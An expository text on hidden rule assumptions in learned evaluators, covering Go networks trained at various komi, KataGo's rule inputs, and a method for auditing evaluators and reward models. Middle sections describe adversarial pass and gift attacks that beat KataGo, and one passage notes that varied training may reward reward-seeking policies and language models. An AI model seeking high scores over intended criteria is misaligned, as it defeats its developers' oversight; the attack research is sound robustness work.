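Wu and colleagues' Go network has 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5 in steps of 1. In training, the program plays each game until the owner of every point is settled, then counts Black's lead on the board. It labels the game a win for Black at every komi below that lead and a loss at every komi above it. A lead of 3 gives 16 wins, at komi up to 2.5, and 25 losses, at komi from 3.5 upwards.

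The extra outputs helped even at the usual komi. On human games with a komi of 7.5, the average squared error fell from 0.354 with a single output to 0.346 with 41. In 500 games between versions of the program that differed only in their networks, the version with 41 outputs won 60.4%. When the network also predicted who would own each point, the program won 67.6%. A likely reason is that the 41 labels carry more information than a single label at 7.5, which is the same whether a player loses by half a point or by 40.

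Wu and colleagues also used the other outputs in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones. A program giving a large handicap begins so far behind that every move has a low chance of winning, which makes good moves hard to tell from bad ones. Their program looks for a komi at which the game would be close and shifts the komi it plays for towards that value, with smaller shifts as the game goes on. The table shows how often it beat an older version of itself while giving a handicap, in 250 games per entry.

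| Extra stones for the opponent | 41 outputs, real komi | 41 outputs, shifted komi | Single output, komi shifted in playouts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 80.0% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 57.2% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 41.6% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 18.4% | 10.4% |

The margins of error are as large as 6 percentage points, so some individual differences could be due to chance. But shifting the komi helped at every handicap when the network had an output for the new value, and made little consistent difference when only the playouts could use it.

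All 41 labels come from games in which both players were trying to win at a komi of 7.5. Suppose Black leads by 20 points before komi and gives up 8 to make the win safe. The final lead of 12 counts as a loss at a komi of 15.5, although Black could have won at that komi by playing differently. Morandin and colleagues object to this kind of relabelling for that reason. It gives correct results only if the players converge on the best possible score, and training them to win does not reward that.

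### A curve instead of separate outputs

SAI, the small-board Go program by Morandin and colleagues, covers every komi with two numbers. Its network outputs α, the number of points by which the player to move is expected to lead on the board, and β, which measures how settled the result is. The chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k)))

where k is the komi, counted as positive if White is to move and negative if Black is. Suppose Black is to move and leads by 7 on the board, so α = 7.

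| | Komi 6.5 | Komi 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| β = 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

With β = 1, the result is still uncertain, and one point of komi changes the chance of winning by 24 percentage points. With β = 10, the game is practically over, and the same point decides who wins. Early in a game on a full-sized board, β can be far lower.

The curve seems to have a reasonable shape. With α = 4.3 and β = 0.18, it stays within about 2 percentage points of the outputs that Wu and colleagues list for their example position, at all 17 komi values from −3.5 to 12.5. Most of the remaining error comes from the paired komi values under area scoring. The 41-output network gives 0.42 at both 5.5 and 6.5, while the curve falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

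Training the two numbers is difficult because a game has only one result at one komi. A winning chance of 0.62 at a komi of 6.5 could come from α = 7 and β = 1, or from α = 11.5 and β = 0.1. At 7.5, the first pair gives 0.38 and the second gives 0.60. A network trained only at 6.5 could fit its data perfectly with either pair, so its curve would be unreliable at other komi values.

Morandin and colleagues therefore vary the komi in a way that keeps the games competitive. Each game starts with a komi drawn from the network's curve for the empty board. After a game, the program may return to a position where one side was ahead, set the komi to make that position even, and play a new game from there. Many positions then appear in two games with different komi, which helps separate α from β. This also solves most of the relabelling problem, because the program chooses its moves in the new game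 using the new komi.

In the first experiments, the network did not receive the komi as an input. Given the komi, it could have output a different α and β for each value, with each pair correct only at that komi. In tests on a 7 × 7 board, where the correct komi is 9, the design produced very strong players.

### Komi and rules as inputs in KataGo

KataGo receives its rules as inputs. Its network takes the board and a short list of numbers that describe the whole game. It multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix and adds the results at every point on the board, so a change of komi can affect the evaluation everywhere. The table lists the rule inputs used in the 2019 version.

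| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| Komi | komi divided by 15, with opposite signs for the two players |
| Type of ko rule | 1 for simple ko, 0 for superko |
| Version of superko | 0.5 for positional, −0.5 for situational, 0 for simple ko |
| Suicide | 1 if allowed, 0 if not |
| Parity | a value calculated from the komi and whether the board size is odd or even |

Ko rules prevent endless repetition. Simple ko forbids a player from immediately recapturing if that would restore the previous position. Positional superko forbids restoring any earlier arrangement of stones, and situational superko forbids it only if the same player would be next to move. A suicide move removes the player's own stones. The parity input helps because under area scoring usually only every second point of komi matters, and Wu considers this extremely hard for a network to learn on its own.

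These inputs are useful only because the rules varied in training. In 95% of games, Wu drew the komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and rounded it to the nearest half point. In the other 5%, the standard deviation was 10. Excluding games with an adjusted komi, about three quarters had a komi from 6 to 8, and about 1.3% had a komi of 0.5 or lower, which is still about 33,000 of the run's 2.5 million games. Wu also randomized which of the two versions of superko applied and whether suicide was allowed.

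The network had inputs for simple ko and Japanese rules, but the 2019 run never used either. Training therefore did nothing to determine the scores the network would give with those inputs switched on, as with the fractional settings in Leela Zero. Komi varied in training but was always 7.5 in the test for accepting a new network. The new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the old one, so it could get worse at other komi values and still pass.

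Wu later varied the rules further. In *AI Training*, Elom0 proposed that all networks train without komi to be neutral. Wu replied as lightvector that KataGo now sets the komi to the value it estimates to be fairest and then randomizes it. Training also varies between Chinese and Japanese scoring and uses board sizes from 7 × 7 to 19 × 19. Elom0's proposal would not make a network neutral, because a komi of 0 in every game is as much a background constant as 7.5.

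It is hard to tell how much training on varied rules slows learning or weakens play. The 2019 version of KataGo came within 7 rating points of a strong Leela Zero network with about a fifth of the self-play computation, so training on many values of komi didn't prevent fast learning. But KataGo had many other improvements, and Wu did not test a version with fixed rules. He did test one that trained only on 19 × 19 boards. It learned slightly more slowly at first, but later became slightly stronger on that board size, and its lead grew over time. He suggests that playing well on small boards uses up part of a network's limited capacity. Playing well under varied rules might use some of it too.

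KataGo's public training run began in November 2020, and by 2026 volunteers had contributed more than 92 million games to it. A single network still handled many rules and board sizes. Few projects have that much data to cover combinations of rules.

### Settings that training left out

Outside board games, an evaluator that takes a goal as an extra input is usually called a universal value function. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) trained one on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and it also gave useful values for goals in the fourth room. Contextual reinforcement learning extends the idea to settings such as gravity, friction or the weight of a load, and RewardAnything does something similar with written grading criteria.

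How well an evaluator handles new settings depends on how the value changes between settings. At the fork, the value of each path is a linear function of the step cost. An evaluator trained at costs of 0.25 and 0.75 could therefore extend both lines to 1.5 and get the right values, 1 for the near goal and −2 for the far one. The value of the fork itself is the value of the better path, which is 8 at a cost of 0.25, 4 at 0.75 and 1 at 1.5. Extending a line through the first two of these values gives −2 at 1.5 instead of 1, because the slope changes at a cost of 1, where the near goal becomes the better choice.

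Adding training at a cost of 1.5 doesn't remove the problem if there is no training at the costs in between. A straight line between the values at 0.25 and 1.5 gives 3.8 at a cost of 1, where the true value is 2. This is a simple example of Chapman and colleagues' point about learning from few contexts. The evaluator's estimates between and beyond its training settings depend on a hidden assumption about the shape of the value function. That assumption is most likely to be wrong near a setting where the best action changes.

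### When the rule behind an input changes

When a network takes the rules as an input, what it learns about each rule depends on how the training program implements that rule. Around the start of 2021, KataGo corrected its version of Japanese rules, which had mishandled double ko death, a position in which a group is dead even though captures can go back and forth in two places. To evaluate such positions correctly, both the software and the network have to be up to date. The corrected rules are in version 1.8 and later, but according to KataGo's rules page, networks trained before 2021, or early in that year, may still misjudge these positions in the new versions.

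The input for Japanese rules is the same before and after the correction, so an old network running in new software still evaluates positions by the old definition. The mismatch affects few games, and the search can correct some errors by playing positions out under the new rules. Still, although the choice of rules was an input to the old network, the details of those rules stayed constant throughout its training.

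The same name can also refer to different rules. According to KataGo's documentation, "Chinese rules" on the Go server OGS include positional superko, while Chinese tournaments normally use simple ko. An operator who chooses a setting by name can therefore give even an up-to-date network the wrong rule.

### Did the pass attack exploit a rule mismatch?

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo. Their first success, the pass attack, won 99.9% of games against what was then KataGo's strongest network. The network played without search, which made it about as strong as one of the top 100 players in Europe. Training the attacking program took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the program loses to human amateurs.

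The attacker takes a small corner and scatters weak stones through the much larger area that KataGo surrounds. KataGo estimates that it has a high chance of winning and passes before capturing those stones. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. The games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a form of area scoring designed for computers, in which stones left on the board normally count as alive. The attacker therefore scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for empty areas that also touch the attacker's stones.

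Many Go players thought this was a scoring trick. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, critics pointed out that two humans would agree that the scattered stones were dead and KataGo had won. Some also argued that the match was scored under different rules from the ones KataGo had trained on. In its training games, players didn't have to capture dead stones inside territory surrounded by pass-alive groups, which the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. If the match had ignored that exception, KataGo would have been playing correctly for the wrong rules, as DeepZenGo may have done.

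Wang and colleagues reply that the match used the same exception and that KataGo received the correct rules as inputs. They had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass earlier against humans. One author added in the discussion that the exception did not apply in the published example games, because KataGo's surrounding stones were not pass-alive. KataGo therefore lost under its own training rules. One critic checked the definition of pass-alive and withdrew the claim of a mismatch.

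The effect of search supports Wang and colleagues' account. If KataGo had the wrong rules, looking further ahead would not stop it from passing. But *Pass attack*, their page about the method, says that even a small amount of search is enough to stop the attack. When KataGo examined 8 positions per move, they could still win 88% of games by simulating its search exactly, but only 15% with an approximation that took less computation. According to the LessWrong discussion, KataGo's developer reproduced the failure without search but not with even a tiny amount.

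Another participant raised an objection that still stands, arguing that such positions are rare in training and look like ones in which passing is safe, so the network's initial output is wrong even though the program has the right rules. KataGo's developer estimated that the rules used in the match had made up a few percent of training data, rising to 10% or perhaps 20%. Much of the rest used territory scoring, under which two passes in KataGo start a clean-up phase instead of ending the game. Players can capture dead stones in this phase without losing points, so passing early loses no points either.

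A network that gave too little weight to the scoring input would therefore pass too early under area scoring. It would have a hidden assumption about the rules even though it receives them as input, and this would fit everything known about the attack. But no published test seems to change only this input in these positions, so a lack of similar training examples is an equally good explanation. KataGo had trained on the rules the researchers used to score it, despite claims to the contrary.

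Wang and colleagues then banned KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory. The original attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the ban introduced another assumption, that playing on is never harmful. This is false in a seki, where the first player to move can lose their stones. In one example, the ban turned a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5.

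Training against the modified program also produced a new attack, which surrounds and captures a ring-shaped group so large that the winner is not in dispute under the scoring rules. The attack beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough to be superhuman.

### The gift attack and ko rules

A later attack looks even more like a misunderstanding of the rules. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) trained a program that beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. KataGo repeatedly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but positional superko forbids this because it would restore an earlier arrangement of the board. The attacker uses the delay to save a group that should have died.

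*Positional adversarial training*, a page with games from the study, describes a game in which, by move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. It first offers two stones at move 206, when this is still harmless, and keeps making the same offer. At move 344 the offer brings a dead group back to life, and another at move 366 loses the game.

Tseng and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that KataGo was evaluating the position as if simple ko applied, which would allow the recapture. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network has an input that marks moves those rules forbid. More importantly, giving up the stones would not benefit KataGo even if superko did not apply, so assuming simple ko would not explain why it gave them up.

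The input that marks forbidden moves is also less helpful than it sounds, because when KataGo decides whether to give up the stones, the recapture is not yet a possible move and can't be marked. The network has to recognize the danger from the pattern of stones, or the search has to find it by looking ahead. The attack does become less effective as KataGo searches more. The ko rule explains why the mistake is so damaging, but not why KataGo makes it.

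### Varied training and reward-seeking

Varying the rules in training is the main way to stop an evaluator from absorbing them, but it may also affect what a policy learns. If training is split equally among ten environments, a habit that helps in all ten is rewarded ten times as often as a habit that helps in only one. The reward-seeking described earlier helps in all ten, so more varied training might favour it. A language model trained under many different grading criteria could learn to follow whichever criteria it receives, as its developers intend, or to look for whatever earns a high score.

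## How to test an evaluator for hidden assumptions

Training an evaluator under varied rules and giving it the rules as input make hidden assumptions less likely, but an operator who inherits a trained evaluator often can't tell which rules varied during training. The operator can audit it by listing the training constants, changing one rule at a time, comparing the scores with known answers, and continuing to check once the evaluator is in use.

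### Step 1: List the training constants

The auditor lists every setting that could affect a score and marks each one as an input, varied but hidden, or fixed. The table does this for some of the evaluators described so far.

| Evaluator | Setting | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's value network | komi | fixed at 7.5 |
| KataGo, 2019 run | komi | input |
| KataGo, 2019 run | simple ko | fixed, although the network has an input for it |
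| Robot controller without a clock | time left in the episode | varied but hidden |
| Conventional reward model | which judge made the choice | varied but hidden |
| Conventional reward model | the judges' instructions | usually fixed, often undocumented |

Rule settings should be marked as fixed or varied based on the training records, not the network's design. KataGo has an input for simple ko, for example, but that setting counts as fixed because it was never switched on during training. Counting how often each value occurred is even better, since a setting that had the same value in 99% of games is nearly fixed.

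Published documentation schemes cover part of the list. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers revise throughout a system's life. The document's questions cover the planning horizon, the scaling of the reward's terms, the dynamics developers left out, and tricks such as normalizing the inputs. For simulations, developers give the range of each parameter, and a range with only one value is a fixed constant. The document also includes a change log and a list of events that should trigger a new review. None of the questions directly covers which settings never varied, so an auditor would have to add that one.

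*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents reward reports as a companion to model cards, which describe a trained model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset.

Documentation for reward models is thinner. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which grades developers on what they disclose, checks whether they publish their instructions to people who create training data. These instructions generally specify which styles or values to prioritize, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). The same paper treats it as a presumption, not a fact, that a reward model's preferences come only from the data collected for it. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the starting model belongs on the list too. For the undocumented preference datasets that Yu, Zeng and colleagues describe, the safest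 mark is "fixed, value unknown".

### Step 2: Change one rule and hold the situation fixed

An intervention test changes one rule, keeps everything else the same, and compares the evaluator's scores before and after. The auditor should write down the expected result beforehand, because almost any change can look reasonable afterwards. The prediction may be a direction (the score should fall), a size (it should fall by 10), or no change.

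Software testers call such a prediction a metamorphic relation. It links two runs of a program, so a tester can find an error without knowing the correct output of either run. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies, uses these relations where nobody knows the correct output.

An evaluator with no input for the rule gives the same score before and after the rule changes, so the auditor needs to run it only once. The auditor then needs to find out whether the correct score changes, and by how much.

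An auditor can test a game network on a Go position that looks finished and in which Black is certain to lead by 7 points on the board. Under area scoring, the auditor can make three predictions.

| Change in komi | Expected change in Black's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 6.5 to 7.5 | falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 |
| 5.5 to 6.5 | stays at nearly 1 |
| any increase | never rises by more than a small tolerance |

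A network that ignores komi passes the last two tests and fails only the first. An audit made up of sign and invariance tests could therefore miss the fault it was meant to detect, unless it also required the score to change in at least one case.

At the fork, raising the step cost from 0.25 to 1.5 should lower the value of the near goal by 2.5, to 1, and the value of the far goal by 10, to -2. An evaluator that lowers both by 2.5 changes them in the right direction but leaves the far goal at 5.5, so the agent still goes there instead of to the near goal.

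Nobody can work out a real robot's values by hand, but the auditor can save a state in a simulator, change the load, run the policy many times from that state, and compare the average return with the evaluator's score. A test that needs less computation relies on the fact that removing options can't improve the best possible result. If a controller may always use less than full force, a stronger motor can do everything a weaker one can, so the optimal value should not rise when the motor gets weaker. This relation can fail for a fixed policy, because a controller tuned to a weak motor may overshoot with a strong one. The auditor therefore has to know whether the evaluator estimates the value of the best policy or of a particular one.

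To test a rule-conditioned reward model, the auditor reverses the criterion and checks whether the model's ranking of two answers also reverses. Suppose the model compares a short answer and a long one that are equally accurate. With a criterion that favours brevity, it scores the short answer 1.5 higher. With one that favours detail, it still scores the short answer 0.3 higher. Half the difference between these gaps, 0.6, is its response to the criterion. Half their sum, 0.9, is its preference for the short answer regardless of the criterion. The scores moved in the right direction, but the model fails the test because the ranking didn't reverse.

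The reversal test that Bagaria and colleagues ran on a small judge model had a weakness, because a single answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. Comparing pairs of answers avoids this problem, since one answer can't be both better and worse than another by the same standard.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without seeing the answers, using about 43,000 criteria from HealthBench. It scored above 0.5 on standard measures, and in some cases above 0.8, even after they corrected for the imbalance in verdicts. Part of this success may not come from a hidden assumption in the judge, since some criteria are harder to meet than others, so they then reversed the criteria and the answers.

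An auditor can test a conventional reward model, which takes no written criterion that could be reversed, by choosing pairs of answers that the old and new guidelines rank differently and checking which guidelines the model's scores match. Some of these pairs can come from a benchmark that ranks answers under written principles, such as RABench.

Some edits to the input should not change an evaluator's judgment. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) cites evidence that reward models change their preferences when "I am a woman." comes before otherwise identical answers. The paper also warns that invariance isn't always right, because some tasks require treating groups differently. The expected result therefore depends on the task as well as the edit.

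Small shifts can also be due to chance, which *Reward Auditor* (2025) checks with a paired permutation test. If an edit makes no real difference, each pair's score gap is as likely to grow as to shrink. The auditor randomly flips the signs of the observed changes many times and counts how often the average is at least as extreme as the real one. If the edit made no difference, the chance that the gaps in ten pairs would all shrink is 1 in 1,024. The test doesn't assume that the changes follow a bell curve. Under several kinds of edit, they didn't follow one for nearly every reward model that *Reward Auditor* covers.

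### Step 3: Compare the scores with known answers

An intervention test compares an evaluator with itself. In parts of Go and chess, an auditor can also compare it with the truth.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used a program that solves certain Go endgames exactly. It divides the board into independent areas, works out the value of each, and combines the results. Their hardest test was a set of 22 published problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also tested versions of these problems with more clearly separated areas, and positions from games that the solver had played perfectly. The table gives the percentage of positions in which a strong KataGo network chose a winning move.

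| Test set | Positions | Network alone | Search limited to 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one large problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier, largely because many of their positions have 4 to 10 winning moves, while the original problems have one or two. The 126 positions also come from only nine problems, so they are less varied than 126 separate problems would be.

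The strong network's success rate rose at first as the search limit increased, then fell as the limit grew towards 102,400 visits. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win against the solver in 90.8% of the perfect-game positions. One wrong move can lose a game, so a high success rate per move still allows a fair number of losses.

An evaluator can choose the correct move but score it wrongly, so an audit should check both the move and the score. In one problem, KataGo's estimated winning chance stayed below 40% for every move, including the only one that wins, in searches of more than 200,000 visits. In another, it gave high chances to both winning and losing moves. Husna and Müller suggest measuring these errors directly in future work, since winning moves should score close to 1 and losing moves close to 0.

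The same problems would make a good test for komi. Taking one point of komi from White turns a half-point win into a half-point loss, so the evaluator's estimate of White's chance of winning should fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The auditor should use only positions that the evaluator scores correctly at its usual komi. Otherwise, a failure could come from misreading the position rather than from an assumption about the rules.

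Chess has many positions with known results that can be used to test an evaluator. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on every non-trivial position in several three- and four-piece endgames. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In 20.6 million four-piece positions, a strong network without search made 47,581 mistakes, a rate of 0.23%. With a search of 400 simulations per move, it made 714, or about one in 29,000.

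The average error rate hides weak spots. Only 3.4% of queen-versus-rook positions were draws, and the network alone made mistakes in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. It also made more mistakes in groups of positions that were rarer in the tables. Haque and colleagues hadn't checked how often each group appeared in training, but the pattern suggests reporting separate error rates for each kind of position and each rule setting, rather than one total.

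### Checking relations when the answers are unknown

Most positions have no known value, but some pairs of positions must have equal values. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes four chess tests based on this idea. Playing the only legal move or the best move shouldn't change the evaluation, nor should swapping the two players' positions. Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change it either.

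They ran the tests on Leela, which examined 400 positions per evaluation. Its scores ranged from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so a difference of 0.5 corresponds to 25 percentage points of expected score.

| Test | Samples | Differences above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
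| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped players | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

When the two scores differ greatly, at least one must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Searching eight times as many positions reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

The method also works outside games. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, then a current model, for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. In 10.9% of cases, the two probabilities added up to more than 120% or less than 80%. Telling the model to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9%, but inconsistency between differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

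The bail test could reveal an ignored rule because it changes something that should matter and checks which way the output moves. The chess tests can't reveal one because they never change the rules. A Go network trained at a komi of 7.5 can give a position and its mirror image the same score, and both scores can be wrong at a komi of 6.5.

### Probes, saliency maps and EPIC

If an evaluator fails an intervention test, an auditor can examine it with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property, such as the komi or a robot's load, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it.

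In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a probe can recover a property from a network even when that property never varied in the network's training. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then froze the networks and trained a probe to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

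Much of the information came from the networks' initial word representations. In a related test, replacing these with random ones lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. Similarly, a probe could find the load in a controller that had only ever carried one load, because the load affects the joint movements in its input. This would not be evidence that the controller's value estimates account for the load. Finding the komi in KataGo would be even less informative, since the operator supplies it.

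A probe can find information that a network doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity in the parts of the network that represent the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those parts. In the final layer, probes could read the count there, but replacing the activity no longer changed the answer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that a common kind of linear probe can predict its target well from a direction in the network's activity that doesn't control the output. It recommends tuning probes by the effect of interventions instead of by accuracy alone.

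A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affect its score. Michaud and colleagues used a pixel map of this kind in their grid world, where several more elaborate saliency methods worked poorly. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested saliency maps on Atari games and concluded that they are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them. They found that the explanations researchers draw from these maps are often subjective and impossible to disprove. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a map describes one input and depends on technical choices, such as the baseline for comparison.

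Saliency maps can't highlight a background constant, because the constant isn't an input. At most, they can highlight an input that stands in for it, such as the colour inputs in Leela Zero.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy on either. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, it first converts both to a standard form that removes any shaping term. It then computes the correlation ρ between them and converts it to a distance:

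D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 between identical rewards and 1 between exactly opposite ones. In the original experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward performed, even in new environments.

EPIC is designed to ignore changes that multiply all rewards by a positive number or add a constant to them, although both changes can affect what an agent learns in the cases described earlier. An auditor who used only EPIC would therefore find a distance of 0 between a reward model and a copy with doubled scores.

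EPIC also needs a true reward for comparison, and Michaud and colleagues point out that people who need a learned reward usually don't have a true one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's conversion to standard form evaluates the learned reward on steps unlike those in its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to what is at stake in a given environment. Two rewards' agreement on steps that are impossible in that environment can outweigh their disagreement on possible steps.

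### Step 4: Monitor the evaluator in use

Rules can change after an audit, and some changes are easy to detect. In the step-cost example, raising the cost from 0.25 to 1.5 shifts the temporal-difference error by −1.25 at every step. Without noise, a program that computes this error would detect the change after one move.

With noise, the program has to add up evidence. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, do this with a running sum of rewards. To detect a fall, they compute

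Wₙ = min(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Rₙ − μ₀ + ησ₀)

where Rₙ is the latest reward, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the change, and η sets how large a fall to tolerate. While nothing has changed, the sum tends to return to 0. After a large enough fall in the average reward, it keeps dropping until it passes a threshold and sets off an alarm.

The same sum can use temporal-difference errors in place of rewards. Suppose these errors averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and η = 0.5. At the new step cost, the sum falls by an average of 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75 per step and reaches a threshold of −6 after about 8 steps.

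A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach. When the program is given the dynamics before and after the change, a related method's detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Going from one false alarm every 1,000 steps to one every million would therefore only about double the delay.

The agent's behaviour also affects detection. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues found that an agent managing a shop's stock detects a change in demand fastest by keeping the inventory full. This is presumably because once a shelf is empty, the agent can't observe how many more customers would have bought something. But full shelves may not earn the most, so an operator may have to give up some reward to detect changes faster. An operator could use a second copy of the agent to check states that the first never visits, but Störck and colleagues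 note that most deployed industrial systems exist in only one copy.

A change of komi gives no such signal during a game. There is no reward until the end, so the temporal-difference error is the change in the estimated chance of winning from one position to the next. An evaluator with the wrong komi can estimate a steady 99% chance of winning until the final score shows a loss. Even then, the error appears only if the two komi values give the game different winners. Resigned games have no final score, but an operator can recover some of this evidence by having the program play a sample of them to the end.

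Operators should also check calibration separately for each rule setting by comparing the average predicted chance of winning with the actual share of wins. Suppose an evaluator is accurate at a komi of 7.5 but underestimates Black's chance of winning by 8.4 percentage points at 6.5, the gap in the example position from the multi-komi network. If 100 of 1,000 games use 6.5, the error over all games is 0.84 points, well within the standard error of about 1.6. In the 6.5 group, the error is 8.4 points with a standard error of 4.9, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With 400 games at that komi, the standard error would be about 2.5 and the error would be easy to detect.

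A gap in calibration may come from a difference in the players' strength, as in the human games at a komi of 0.5, rather than from a hidden assumption about the komi. Grouping games by the players' ratings as well as the komi would help separate these causes.

Normal use may never reveal that a reward model's criteria are out of date, because it provides nothing like a game's final score. The operator has to create a check by asking new judges to grade a sample of answers under the current guidelines. User ratings can't replace these grades, because users apply their own standards.

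### How many cases to test

In the human Go games described earlier, using a komi of 7.5 instead of 6.5 would have reversed the result in 0.78% of cases. If a share p of games exposes an error, the chance that n random games all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 games and p = 0.0078, this is 46%. For a 95% chance of including at least one revealing game, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

or 383 games. A clean result from 100 games is therefore weak evidence. At the same level of confidence, it rules out only failure rates above about 3%.

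Choosing test games that are more likely to expose the error takes less work than adding more games. If 10% of the games expose it, 29 are enough to detect it, and if half do, 5 are enough. In an endgame where Black is certain to lead by 7, every test at a komi of 6.5 exposes it. The earlier test used 2,630 half-point games for the same reason.

The threshold at which the better choice changes may lie in a rule instead of the position. At the fork, the far goal is better when the step cost is below 1, and the near goal is better when it is above 1. At a cost of 0.9, the near goal is worth 2.2 and the far goal 2.8. At 1.1, they are worth 1.8 and 1.2. An evaluator frozen at a cost of 0.25 leads to the far goal in both cases, which is right at 0.9 but wrong at 1.1. A thousand tests at random costs below 1 would never produce a wrong choice.

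Testing the scores themselves requires different cases. The frozen evaluator's error is largest on long paths and at costs far from 0.25, so those are the best cases to test, even when the choice is obvious.

When nobody knows where the threshold is, a program can search for failures. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions with the largest inconsistencies and keeps the worst results. With Leela searching 1,600 positions per evaluation, differences above 0.5 occurred in 0.05% of random boards, compared with 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% in three runs of the algorithm.

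Targeted tests measure how badly an evaluator fails, but not how often it will fail in use. To estimate that, the auditor weights the failure rate in each kind of case by how common that kind of case is. If an evaluator fails every half-point endgame and these occur in 0.78% of games, it should fail in about 0.78% of games. The estimate could be too low for a program that gives away points when it is ahead.

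### What a passed audit cannot show

An audit covers only the constants on its list, and usually changes them one at a time. With seven settings and three possible values for each, there are 14 single changes from the training setup but 2,187 combinations. Errors can also cancel, as they did when a wrong komi partly made up for a wrong assumption about the players. Correcting only one error would then make the scores worse.

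Adding more tests can't remove one limit on auditing reward models. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study corrections for a single bias, such as a preference for long answers. A correction can succeed, shift the problem to another bias, or go too far and make the answers worse. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of audit answers can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

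Training moves a language model towards whatever answers the reward model scores highest, including answers unlike any in the audit. So two corrected reward models can agree on every audited answer and still produce language models that behave differently.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty had caused both problems.

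They also surveyed 30 published corrections for biases of this kind and found that none came with the evidence needed to show it had worked. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two language models, or to choose the best of many answers from each, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the results. This can show whether the correction reduced one measured bias but increased another, but the reward model still passes if the correction makes answers worse in a way that nobody measures.
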